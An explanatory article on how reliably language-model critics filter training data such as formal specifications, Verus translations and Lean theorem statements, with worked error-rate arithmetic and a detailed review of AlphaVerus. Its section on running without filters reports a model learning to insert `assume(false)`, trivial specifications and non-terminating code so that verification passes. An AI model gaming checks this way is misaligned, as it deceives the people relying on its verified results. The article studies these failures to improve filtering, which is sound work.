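# How reliably language-model critics filter training data when there are no test cases

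## What a data filter decides and how its errors are counted

Critic filtering uses one language model to screen training data for another. The screening model, which papers call a critic, a judge, a grader or an "LLM-as-a-judge", reads a candidate item and returns a verdict, and a script keeps or discards the item accordingly. An item can be a task for a model to practise on, a formal statement of what a program must do, or a finished answer for a model to imitate. Developers rely on critics because training sets are now too large for people to read, and because many items have no test that a computer could run to settle whether they are right. Without such a test, the critic's mistakes pass straight into the training set.

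### Where the filter sits

Developers gather more tasks than they will use, by collecting them from public code repositories, buying them from vendors or having a model write them, and then filter them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first model with freely downloadable parameters, describes cutting a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million before the final training run. Critics removed some of the tasks, and scripts removed those that would not run. The company also used trial attempts to find and remove tasks that were too easy or too hard to teach the model anything.

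The critic's job depends on how the filtered data will be used. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, so the filter must judge outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success, so the filter must judge the tasks and their scorers. Reflection AI used separate graders for these two jobs when filtering its tool-use data. Its "task-level graders" decided whether a task was good enough for reinforcement learning, and its "trace-level graders" decided whether a recorded attempt was fit to imitate. Output filters can remove a large share of the data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on teaching models which permissions to grant to subordinate agents, used the model GLM-5.2 as its critic and discarded 1,542 of 4,413 recorded runs, keeping the rest for training.

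Kept items can also be used as worked examples in a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) does this to translate programs into a language with machine-checked proofs. A bad example that passes the filter in one round there can spoil later rounds.

### Wrong specifications and wrong outputs

A specification states what an output must do, and the output is the program, proof or answer that someone produces for it. Either can be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example task that can illustrate both kinds of error. The task is to take a sorted list of numbers and a number k, and print the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the right answer is 1.

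Suppose a program reads a 20 from the middle of the list and prints 2. The specification is correct, but the output is wrong.

Now suppose someone translates the task into a formal specification, a set of logical conditions that a proof checker can compare with code, and writes only that the printed position must contain k. This specification is too weak, so the proof checker will certify the faulty program. Another translation might accept only positions inside the list, which is too strong because it forbids the answer −1 and makes a correct program fail. The proof checker works correctly in both cases, but it only compares code with the specification and can't check whether the specification matches what the task's author intended.

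Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the author meant to allow, and F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful when F = R, too weak when F contains a pair that is not in R, and too strong when R contains a pair that is not in F. A specification can be both too weak and too strong.

Tasks in ordinary language can go wrong in the same two ways. A typical software-repair task pairs a description of a fault with hidden tests, which may accept wrong repairs or reject correct ones. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a critic examined 17,861 such tasks, all of which had already passed a mechanical check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference repair. The critic rejected nearly half of them, 30.0% as too loose and 17.6% as too restrictive. It wrote trial repairs and ran them through the scorer used in training, so the scores it cites come from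 execution.

A critic that judges outputs can take the specification as given, but a critic that judges specifications has to compare them with what someone intended. That intention exists only as informal text, if anyone wrote it down.

### Why tests are often missing

Test-based verification runs an output on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it covers only those inputs. It also requires known answers, which do not exist for a task that a model has just invented. If the same model supplies an answer, that answer needs checking too.

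Open-ended work may have no single right answer. Reflection AI trained Beam to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations, for which there is usually "no simple unit test", so it had a critic with access to tools inspect the finished files instead. Tests can also be missing because a formal language is too new to have much existing code, which is where examples and tests normally come from. Verus, a language for verifying Rust programs, had fewer than ten public repositories when Aggarwal and colleagues wrote in December 2024, while Rust had millions of code examples.

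The hardest case is a specification that may itself be wrong. Testing it requires examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong outputs, which someone has already labelled according to what the specification is meant to accept. The specification must also be executable, and Verus specifications are logical statements that normally can't be run. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles specifications into executable checks, and took their examples from Codeforces, a programming-competition site where contestants try to break one another's solutions with difficult inputs. Few specifications have such examples available. The alternatives are reference specifications written by experts, which are expensive, and model critics, which are cheap but approximate.

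### Origins

Filtering training data with language-model critics grew out of research on supervising models whose answers people find hard to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, June 2022) tested models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The experiments gave no clear sign that the models' written critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, which suggests that a model may detect a flaw without stating it. That December, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's preference labels and trained on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the "LLM-as-a-judge" for evaluating chatbots and found that strong models agreed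 with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure is for preferences between chat answers and does not show how reliably a model can judge whether a specification or a program is correct. Weeks later, *AlpaGasus* (2023) applied such a judge to training data by having ChatGPT score each example from 0 to 5 and fine-tuning only on examples that scored above a threshold.

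### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest verdict is a yes or no. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) ask a critic whether a piece of code meets a given requirement. Developers often combine several such answers. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of software-repair tasks, keeps a task only if gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all rate its description adequate to work from. Reflection AI required only a majority of three votes for its synthetic office tasks. It used a different model family for these votes because a single family had both written the tasks and judged them during writing.

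Scores give the developer a dial. The critic in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for agents that create their own tools, awards marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as realism and verifiability; a task stays only if every mark is above 3 and the critic also calls the task solvable. *DKL* (2026) turns the dial as far as it goes: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rates question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and everything below 10 is out. Saunders and colleagues obtain a finer scale by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its two possible answers when asked whether a text contains flaws:

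score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

A stricter cut-off catches more flawed items and discards more good ones with them.

When an item is derived from an earlier text, the critic can compare the two. AlphaVerus translates programs into Verus from Dafny, an older verification language. It collects several judgments on whether each translation matches the original and drops the translation if enough are negative. The comparison is useful only to the extent that the original is correct.

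Some filters also ask for reasons. The filter in *Frontis-MA1* (2026) screens machine-learning tasks after a separate check that they run. It judges each task on five dimensions, including the task's validity and whether its data is sufficient, and keeps only tasks it marks "recommended". In the longest of Jin and Chen's prompts, the model answers yes or no, explains a no, and then supplies corrected code. A prose explanation helps a human reader, but someone still has to judge whether it is true, whereas a computer can run the corrected code and the original and compare the results. Counterexamples and tests can also be checked by running them.

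### Acceptance, rejection and the base rate

Whatever form the verdict takes, the item ends up kept or discarded, and the filter can err either way. The false acceptance rate, b, is the share of flawed items that the filter keeps. The false rejection rate, a, is the share of sound items, meaning items without flaws, that it throws away. The quality of the kept data depends on a third number, the base rate p, which is the share of items that were sound before filtering. Out of all candidates, a share p(1 − a) is sound and survives, and a share (1 − p)b is flawed and survives. Hence

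purity = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

yield = 1 − a

where purity is the share of kept items that are sound, and yield the share of sound items that survive.

A hypothetical filter with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 screens 1,000 items from a good source and, separately, 1,000 from a poor one.

| Base rate p | Sound items kept | Flawed items kept | Purity | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 560 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 96.6% | 70% |
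| 0.2 | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 63.6% | 70% |

The critic is equally accurate in both rows, but it produces a nearly clean training set from the good source and a set with more than a third of its items flawed from the poor one. This is because filtering multiplies the odds that an item is sound by (1 − a)/b, which is 7 for this filter. Odds of 4 to 1 become 28 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 4. Halving the false acceptance rate would double the multiplier to 14. Eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 10, though it would also keep the 30% of sound items that the filter now rejects.

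The same ratio sets the threshold in a theoretical result from Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024). *Beyond Model Collapse* proves that, for an idealised two-class problem with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept items learns the task perfectly as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below 1 / [1 + b/(1 − a)]. Above that share it learns the exact opposite of the truth, though the switch is this abrupt only in the limit of infinite data. For the invented filter, the threshold is 87.5% wrong labels, which is also where purity drops to one half.

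Voting changes both error rates. If three critics like the hypothetical one make errors independently and all three must accept an item, false acceptance falls from 10% to 0.1%, but false rejection rises from 30% to 65.7%. If only two must accept, the rates are 2.8% and 21.6%, both lower than for a single critic. Voting helps less when the critics make errors on the same items.

To measure a and b, someone has to label a sample by hand. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them by running the judge over the labelled items and counting its verdicts separately within each true class. The estimates also depend on how researchers draw the sample. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document retrieval, eight language-technology researchers checked 480 decisions by two model filters. At one stage they found 77 flawed items, of which the filter had kept 8 (10.4%), and 163 sound ones, of which it had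 rejected 51 (31.3%), so the invented rates are plausible. But the sample contained 120 passed and 120 failed items by design, so these two error rates are fair estimates for the full data only if the filter passes half of all items. The purity of the passed items, 112 sound out of 120 (93.3%), is a fair estimate for the kept data whatever share the filter passes.

Many papers report less than this. *DKL* gives the share of ill-formed pairs that its filter removes, about 71%, so b is near 0.29 and a is unknown. The office-task filter at Reflection AI kept roughly 42% of its candidates, which would imply a purity of 89% if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, but 71% if a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. Agreement between critics does not establish purity either, since two models can make the same mistake.

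Papers also differ in which event they call "positive". *RARE* treats failure as the positive class, so its "false positives" are sound items that were thrown away, while Jin and Chen use the term for buggy code that the critic accepted. Denominators differ too. The 4.2% of "false negatives" in *RARE* are 20 accepted flawed items out of all 480 decisions, but those 20 are 13.3% of the 150 flawed items in the sample. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the ambiguity if the first is measured as a share of flawed items and the second as a share of sound items.

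## How AlphaVerus rejects flawed specifications without test cases

AlphaVerus translates programs from Dafny into Verus, and Llama 3.1 70B writes each translated specification along with the code and the proof. These specifications have no test cases, and a final stage, the critique phase, tries to discard the flawed ones. Aggarwal and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this phase is the first neural method that can improve specifications without test cases. It consists of fixed text-matching rules, a language-model critic, and a search for trivial programs that a weak specification would accept.

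### The translation loop

The source programs come from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs. Aggarwal and colleagues removed those that pass verification without any proof annotations and kept 562. Each function's specification consists of a precondition, which states which inputs the function may receive, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its result.

Llama 3.1 70B writes 256 candidate translations of each program. In the first round its prompt contains a file of Verus syntax and five examples from the Verus repository. The proof checker runs on every candidate, and those that pass go to the filters. If none pass, the system takes the candidates with correct syntax and tries to repair them. The model receives a candidate together with the proof checker's error messages and writes revised versions, which it can revise again, up to eight levels deep. The system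 chooses which versions to work on with a score:

score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.63. Repaired programs that pass the proof checker also go to the filters.

AlphaVerus adds translations that pass the filters to a pool of worked examples for the next round's prompts. For each repaired program that passes, it also saves the failed versions that led to it, paired with the final program, as examples of how to correct errors.

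### Why a proof checker cannot protect the specification

A proof checker compares code only with the specification it receives, and in AlphaVerus the model writes the specification, the code, and the proof. The model can turn a failure into a pass by improving the code, improving the proof, or weakening the specification, and the checker cannot distinguish between these changes. The repair prompt forbids changes to preconditions and postconditions, except for limits on input size that prevent arithmetic overflow. But that instruction does not help if the first draft of the specification was already too weak.

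Sampling 256 candidates per program makes the problem worse. A candidate with a weak specification is more likely to pass the proof checker than a faithful one that is hard to prove, so selecting by the proof checker alone favours weak specifications.

One example in the AlphaVerus prompts is a function that should compute 2 to the power n, but its postcondition requires only that the result equal itself. Every number meets that condition, so the proof checker would certify a function that always returns 0. An impossible precondition has the same effect, because no input satisfies it and the function can therefore never violate its postcondition.

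### Fixed rules

The first filter searches the program text for a short list of Verus features that make any program pass. One is `assume(false)`, which programmers use temporarily while debugging a proof. It makes the proof checker accept a falsehood as true, and since every statement follows from a falsehood, every proof after it succeeds. The list also includes trivial preconditions and `#[verifier::external]`, which exempts code from checking.

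These rules take almost no compute and produce the same result every time, but they catch only the patterns on the list. Most of them also detect problems outside the specification. For example, a program that contains `assume(false)` may have a faithful specification but code that ignores it.

### The comparison model

The second filter is a critic that reads both the Dafny program and its Verus translation. Its prompt tells it to list the preconditions and postconditions of both programs, compare them step by step, and answer yes or no to whether they are the same. Aggarwal and colleagues write that the critic also compares the algorithms, but the prompt they print covers only these conditions.

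The critic must judge which differences are minor enough to overlook. Verus checks for overflow where Dafny does not, so a faithful translation often needs an extra limit on its inputs. In the prompt's Fibonacci example, a limit of n ≤ 47 is reasonable but n ≤ 5 is not. This program has a more obvious boundary than most, because the 47th Fibonacci number is the last that fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer. The limit of 47 therefore excludes only inputs that the program could not handle anyway.

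AlphaVerus samples the critic 32 times and rejects the translation if at least r of the samples flag it as flawed. The paper gives no value for r in its description of the method, its list of settings or its pseudocode. If the critic wrongly flagged faithful translations in 10% of its samples, independently each time, r = 1 would discard 97% of the faithful translations. Setting r = 32 would discard almost none of them, but would let through any flawed translation that even one sample failed to flag. Repeated sampling also cannot correct a misunderstanding that recurs in every sample, and the critic may share the misunderstanding behind a flawed translation because the same model wrote it.

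In one of the paper's sample translations, the Verus specification doesn't match the Dafny source. The source defines a function R with R(0) = 0. For larger n, R(n) is R(n − 1) − n if R(n − 1) is greater than n, and R(n − 1) + n otherwise. The specification instead requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(n), in the Dafny source | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
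| n(n + 1)/2, in the Verus translation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The two formulas agree up to n = 3 and differ after that. The translated specification is both too weak and too strong, since at n = 4 it allows the wrong answer 10 and forbids the right answer 2. Aggarwal and colleagues present the translation as an example of the system's work, directly after giving the share of programs that passed the filters, so it appears to have passed all three. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows a kind of mistake that a critic could easily share with the translator, because the simpler formula looks right for the first few values.

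### The exploit model

In the third filter, the model receives only the specification and tries to write a trivial program that satisfies it, usually one to five lines long and often returning a constant. If the proof checker accepts any of the model's 32 attempts, AlphaVerus discards the translation and saves the specification and the trivial program as an example for later searches.

Suppose a function should double every number in an array a and return the results in a new array b. A faithful specification has two conditions:

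1. length(b) = length(a)
2. for every i with 0 ≤ i < length(b), b[i] = 2 × a[i]

For a = [3, 5], the only correct result is [6, 10]. Suppose the translation omits the first condition. If b is empty, there is no position i at which the second condition could fail, so a program that always returns an empty array satisfies the specification for every input. The exploit model can write that program in one line, the proof checker accepts it, and AlphaVerus discards the translation. If the translation includes the first condition, the same program fails for every non-empty input array.

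Unlike the comparison model, this filter doesn't require anyone to trust a model's opinion, because the exploit is a program that can be run and the proof checker establishes that it satisfies the specification. However, AlphaVerus does not check that the exploit is wrong. Some functions should return a constant or their input unchanged, and for those a trivial program is the correct solution. The filter can therefore discard faithful specifications of easy tasks.

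A failed search gives much weaker evidence than a successful one. The specification n(n + 1)/2 allows exactly one answer for each input, so no constant satisfies it, even though that answer is often wrong. Some weak specifications also have gaps that no trivial program can exploit. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of model-written Verus specifications, describes a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to belong to the collection, so for the collection [1, 2] and [3] it allows [9]. To exploit this gap, a program must compute the minimum length, so returning a constant is not enough.

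Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, measured how often models find such gaps when the gaps are known to exist. He removed or relaxed one postcondition in each of 12 Verus tasks and asked four models to write incorrect programs that satisfied the weakened specification. A program counted only if it passed the weakened specification, failed the restored one and gave a wrong answer on at least one official test case. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B together succeeded in 26.4% of 144 trials with one attempt and in 59.0% with three independent attempts. With three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest success rate, at 69.4%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B the lowest, at 50.0%.

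So even recent models often missed gaps. AlphaVerus allows 32 attempts, which should help, but it used an older model and looked only for trivial programs. It also samples its attempts independently, a design that Agrawal's results support. When he gave the models compiler, proof-checker and test results between attempts, their success rate fell to 27.1%, less than half the rate without feedback.

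### What the system collected

AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 programs into Verus programs that passed both the proof checker and the filters. The final collection contains 247 translated programs, 102 error trajectories (failed versions with their corrections) and 579 exploit pairs. The number of exploit pairs suggests that weak specifications were common among the candidates, but it can't be converted into a rejection rate because one source program can produce many candidates and several exploits.

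The collected examples made Llama 3.1 70B much better at writing verified code. With 256 samples per problem, it solved 11.8% of the functions in a Verus version of the HumanEval programming benchmark when given ordinary example prompts, and 32.9% when given the AlphaVerus examples and the repair procedure. On a Verus version of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, its score rose from 26.9% to 65.7%. The examples also helped other models, with GPT-4o rising from 27.1% to 37.7% on HumanEval.

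These gains are weak evidence that the collected specifications are faithful, because people wrote the specifications in both benchmarks and the model only had to supply code and proofs. A model can still learn Verus syntax and proof technique from an example that specifies the wrong function.

### What happened without the filters

To test the critique phase, Aggarwal and colleagues removed it entirely and ran the loop on 100 DafnyBench programs. The system soon reported success on a large fraction of them, mostly because the model had learned to write `assume(false)`. The statement appeared in only one program at first, but in later rounds the model used it in all of them, and the number of correct translations stopped growing.

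Bad examples spread because AlphaVerus reuses its examples in later prompts. According to the paper's list of settings, each prompt contains a random half of the available examples, so a single bad example will appear in about half of the next round's prompts. If the model copies `assume(false)` from it, any program will pass verification, including those the model could not otherwise translate, and each success adds another bad example to the pool. If a repair succeeds by inserting `assume(false)`, every failed version that led to it also becomes an example of fixing errors that way.

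After common debugging statements were blocked, the model began producing trivial specifications and using rarer debugging statements that allow infinite loops. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong result, so it can satisfy a postcondition without doing anything. Aggarwal and colleagues also saw translated specifications with small gaps. They give examples of these failures but no counts.

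The experiment shows that a self-improving loop needs some filter, but not that the language-model critic works. A text search is enough to catch `assume(false)`, the main failure in the results, and because the experiment removes all three filters at once, it can't show what each contributes. The paper doesn't report separate runs with the rules alone, with the rules and the comparison model, and with the rules and the exploit model, which would have shown this.

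The paper also does not compare the comparison model's verdicts with human labels. It manually checks model judgments only for a different task, in which GPT-4 looked for collected examples that resembled benchmark problems. The comparison model's false acceptance and false rejection rates are therefore unknown, as is the number of flawed translations among the 247.

### Later measurements of generated specifications

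The closest later evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who in October 2026 evaluated an adapted version of AlphaVerus with the newer model Llama 4 Maverick. Each of their 762 tasks came with a reference specification, so the researchers could test the generated specification on known cases and try to prove it equivalent to the reference. When the prompt included examples, the proof checker accepted 224 of the 762 results. Of those, 74.1% passed the test cases, and the researchers proved that 70.5% of the passing specifications were equivalent to the reference. About 117 of the 224 accepted results, or 52%, therefore had a specification that passed the tests and was proved equivalent.

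The remaining 48% are not all wrong, because the proof checker may fail to prove equivalence even when it holds. Wang and colleagues do not state whether their adaptation kept the critique phase. The result therefore roughly indicates what the proof checker accepts, but it does not measure how well the three filters work.

In their wider results, across four systems and five models, the proof checker accepted 7,081 programs that the researchers could evaluate. Only 104 of these (1.5%) had a provably vacuous specification, meaning a precondition that no input meets or a postcondition that every result meets. Far more, 1,672 (23.6%), failed at least one test case. Vacuous specifications, which fixed rules and trivial exploits catch most easily, were thus a small part of the problem. Most of the flawed specifications did constrain the program, but in the wrong way, which suggests that a filter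 most needs to catch these.

The study also found mistakes in the references. Wang and colleagues used automatic signals to pick out 61 suspicious reference specifications, and reviewers judged 36 of them to be possibly defective. In one, a function returns the smallest element of an array, but the specification does not require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, this requirement was lost in translation from Dafny. Eleven specifications generated by five models for the same task all included it. A critic that compared them with the defective reference would have had reason to reject all eleven.

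A weak specification can let flawed programs through even when no model tries to exploit it. In a second experiment, Agrawal gave Claude Sonnet 5 weakened specifications for 16 tasks and had it write three programs for each. Of the 48 programs, 42 passed the proof checker, but only 14 still passed when he restored the missing postcondition. When the same model had the complete specifications from the start, 44 of its 48 programs passed. A training system that relied on the weakened specifications would have accepted 42 programs, two-thirds of which fail the intended specification.

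### Systems that followed AlphaVerus

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a training system on the corpus that AlphaVerus translated. Unlike AlphaVerus, the system changes the model's parameters. One model proposes new formal specifications, and another tries to write programs that satisfy them. The system fine-tunes the second model on the programs that the proof checker accepts. It then repeats the process with harder or easier proposals, depending on how often the second model succeeds.

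The filter on proposed specifications checks less than the AlphaVerus critique phase does. It removes duplicates and checks that the preconditions and postconditions are valid, using a form of Verus that ignores the program body. It has no comparison model because an invented specification has no source text to compare it with. Faithfulness therefore hardly applies, but the specification must still be useful. One that requires almost nothing produces an easy problem with a worthless solution, and a contradictory one produces a problem that no program can solve. The system labels a problem by the solver's success rate, which cannot distinguish a contradictory specification from one that is merely too hard for the current solver.

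The system started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 70B, and trained on the translated corpus and its own proposals. The trained model solved 25.3% of the MBPP problems and 16.2% of the HumanEval functions in a single attempt, compared with 6.5% and 7.2% for a version of AlphaVerus without the repair step. People wrote the specifications in both benchmarks, so the gains reflect real progress in writing verified programs. On the translated corpus, the trained model scored 65.6%, compared with 24.1% for AlphaVerus. That result is harder to interpret because a program counts as correct whenever it satisfies the translated specification, even if the translation is unfaithful.

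Writing faithful specifications is still difficult for newer models. *VeriScale* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 on Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in the proof language Lean, before and after harder test cases were added. The model's score for code fell from 96.83 to 86.24. Its score for specifications, which must allow correct behaviour and exclude incorrect behaviour, fell from 68.78 to 44.44. If 44% of the specifications entering a filter were faithful, the hypothetical filter from the previous section, with a false rejection rate of 0.3 and a false acceptance rate of 0.1, would produce a set with a purity of about 85%.

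In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (September 2026), Qian, Dong and colleagues tested models on writing a specification from an ordinary-language request and then writing code that satisfies it. Their 400 problems cover C, Java, Rust and Python. A solution counts only if the proof checker accepts the code and if the specification covers every condition on a list that people prepared for the task. Fixed rules and a logic solver check the coverage, without a language-model critic. The solver checks that the model's preconditions don't exclude inputs the task allows, and that its postconditions guarantee at least as much as the listed ones.

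Qian and colleagues conclude that the specifications models write for themselves "remain a major bottleneck". Claude Sonnet 5 produced the best results, using a procedure that breaks the request into small requirements, turns each into a formal condition and has the model check its own specification for gaps. Their scoring method avoids the unknown error rates of the AlphaVerus comparison model, but only because people have already written down what each specification must contain, which nobody has done for a newly translated program.

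## How accurately critics judge formal specifications and theorem statements

The AlphaVerus paper gives no error rates for its comparison model, but both rates can be calculated for a newer critic from results that Agarwal and colleagues published in May 2026. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks in which a model writes a Verus specification for a programming-competition problem, and hidden test cases check the specification. The same difficulty arises when a model translates a mathematical theorem into a formal language. For these translations, researchers have mostly compared critics with human experts.

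### Four checks on a specification

Agarwal and colleagues test a specification's precondition on valid and invalid inputs, and its postcondition on correct and wrong outputs. The table shows these four checks for the binary-search task described earlier, where a program must print the leftmost position of k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is absent.

| What the specification must do | Test case | A faulty specification that fails |
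|---|---|---|
| Accept valid inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| Refuse invalid inputs | 3, 2, 3 | Checks only the length of the list |
| Accept correct outputs | k = 24 in the first list, output −1 | Requires a position inside the list |
| Refuse wrong outputs | k = 20 in the first list, output 3 | Requires only that the position contain k |

A postcondition that accepts wrong outputs lets faulty programs pass verification, but a precondition that accepts invalid inputs can make a correct program fail, because its proof can no longer assume, for example, that an input list is sorted.

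The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each test case. If neither proof succeeds, it compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues added support for collections such as sets and maps, and for conditions that range over several variables at once, so that more kinds of specification could be compiled. They also dropped a step that proves the compiled function equivalent to the specification, because this proof can fail even when the function is good enough for testing.

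Ordinary test suites contain valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can't reveal a specification that accepts too much. The benchmark gets the missing cases from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input designed to break another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects the input, it becomes an example of an invalid input. If the input is valid, Codeforces checks the program's output, which becomes an example of a correct or wrong output. On average, each task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 76.6% of the tasks when specifications only had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and 57.8% when they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

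### GPT-5.3-Codex as a critic of its own specifications

GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 581 specifications, of which 527 compiled. Agarwal and colleagues asked the same model to judge each of the 527, showing it the problem statement, the specification and a few of the original test cases. The critic accepted 310 of the 336 specifications that passed the hidden tests and 49 of the 191 that failed. Its false rejection rate was 7.7% and its false acceptance rate was 25.7%.

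Before filtering, 63.8% of the specifications passed the tests. Keeping only those the critic accepted would leave 359, of which 310 (86.4%) passed. The filter would remove about three-quarters of the flawed specifications, but roughly one in seven of those it kept would still be flawed.

These rates may not hold for other filters. The critic was given a few test cases with known answers, which do not exist for a newly invented task. It also judged its own work and, like the AlphaVerus critic, may have repeated its original misreadings of the problem. Misreading can't explain all the faulty specifications, though. For 187 of the problems that GPT-5.3-Codex specified wrongly, Agarwal and colleagues also had a usable program from the same model, and 153 of those programs were correct. The model could often solve a problem but still failed to express its requirements in logic.

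The labels are also imperfect, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong. Some of the 336 may be flawed, and the critic may have been right to reject some of the 26 specifications counted as false rejections, so the true purity could be lower than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen tests of each kind expose most of the failures that the full set exposes, but this estimate doesn't cover errors that none of the tests can reveal.

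Their case studies cover the model's faulty specifications in general, without singling out the 49 the critic accepted. In one problem, a program must split a range of integers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even. Every correct pair meets this condition, but so does (3, 6), which appeared in two hacks. In another problem, a program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The model required a rectangle but not the smallest ratio. A third problem guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a common point, and the model omitted this guarantee from the precondition.

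### Translated theorems

Developers who train theorem-proving models translate many informal problems into Lean, a proof language widely used in mathematics. A translation may omit an assumption or change the conclusion, and Lean's proof checker, like Verus's, cannot detect such errors.

Translations that compile are often wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, with tools for searching Lean's mathematics library and reading its error messages. Lean compiled 87.2% of the translations, but two critics accepted only 57.7%. The error messages alone raised the share that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, and 22.1 of those points came from translations that the critics rejected. As with repairs in AlphaVerus, the model can get a translation to compile by changing what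 the statement says.

Successful proofs are not good evidence of faithfulness either. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol translated problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, with the correct answers supplied. A small proving model, Gobble-Prover-4B, proved 17.8% of the statements, and an automatic check found three-quarters of the proved statements unfaithful. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the check found only 9.6% of the proved statements unfaithful. The AIME sample is small, but the difference is easy to explain. When the real theorem is too hard for the prover, most of its successes come from bad translations that happen to be easier to prove.

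Critics have filtered such statements since at least 2024, when Xin and colleagues built training data for DeepSeek-Prover. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), pipelines of this type use model-based quality scores, checks for contradictory assumptions and judgments of whether the whole statement is faithful. These filters accept or reject a statement but don't identify which part is wrong.

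### Critics compared with expert labels

In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 problems, each paired with a Lean translation. Half of the translations were correct. People checked 450 of the pairs after DeepSeek-R1 gave a first verdict. The other 50 contain translations that failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. The table gives the error rates of some of the critics they tested in July 2025.

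| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.8% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a critic | 14.4% | 11.6% |

All these critics except the trained one were much more likely to accept a flawed translation than to reject a sound one. Models that reason at length before answering did better. Those without special training accepted between 17.2% and 34.8% of the flawed translations, while models that don't reason this way accepted at least 38.4%.

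Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on 4,000 labelled examples, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. Training reduced false acceptance but nearly tripled false rejection. The odds multiplier (1 − a)/b rose from 3.9 to 6.1, so the trained critic would produce purer data, though it would also discard more sound translations.

The 50 translations that don't compile probably make the critics look more accurate than they would be in practice, since a compiler would remove these before a critic saw them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43 flawed translations. If none of those came from the 50, its false acceptance rate on translations that compile was 43 out of 200, or 21.5%.

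In a small test of the whole pipeline, people checked translations of 50 competition problems. A translation model got 38% right with a single attempt and 54% right when it retried until the result compiled. When it also retried until a trained critic accepted the result, 84% were right.

Retrying gives flawed translations more chances to be accepted. If a critic had a 17.2% chance of accepting each flawed translation, independent of its other verdicts, it would have an 85% chance of accepting at least one of ten flawed attempts at the same problem. Real verdicts on similar translations are probably not independent. In a sample of 500 problems, the pipeline still had no accepted translation for 47.2% of them after 200 attempts each.

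Peng and colleagues used the pipeline to build a collection of 285,957 translated problems. Human checks found between 69% and 100% of the translations correct, depending on the source of the problems. The figure was 73% for the largest source, which supplies 70% of the collection, and weighting each source by its size gives an average of about 77%. The paper does not make clear whether these checks came before or after a final pass by a stronger critic, which Peng and colleagues expected to remove 74.7% of the remaining errors.

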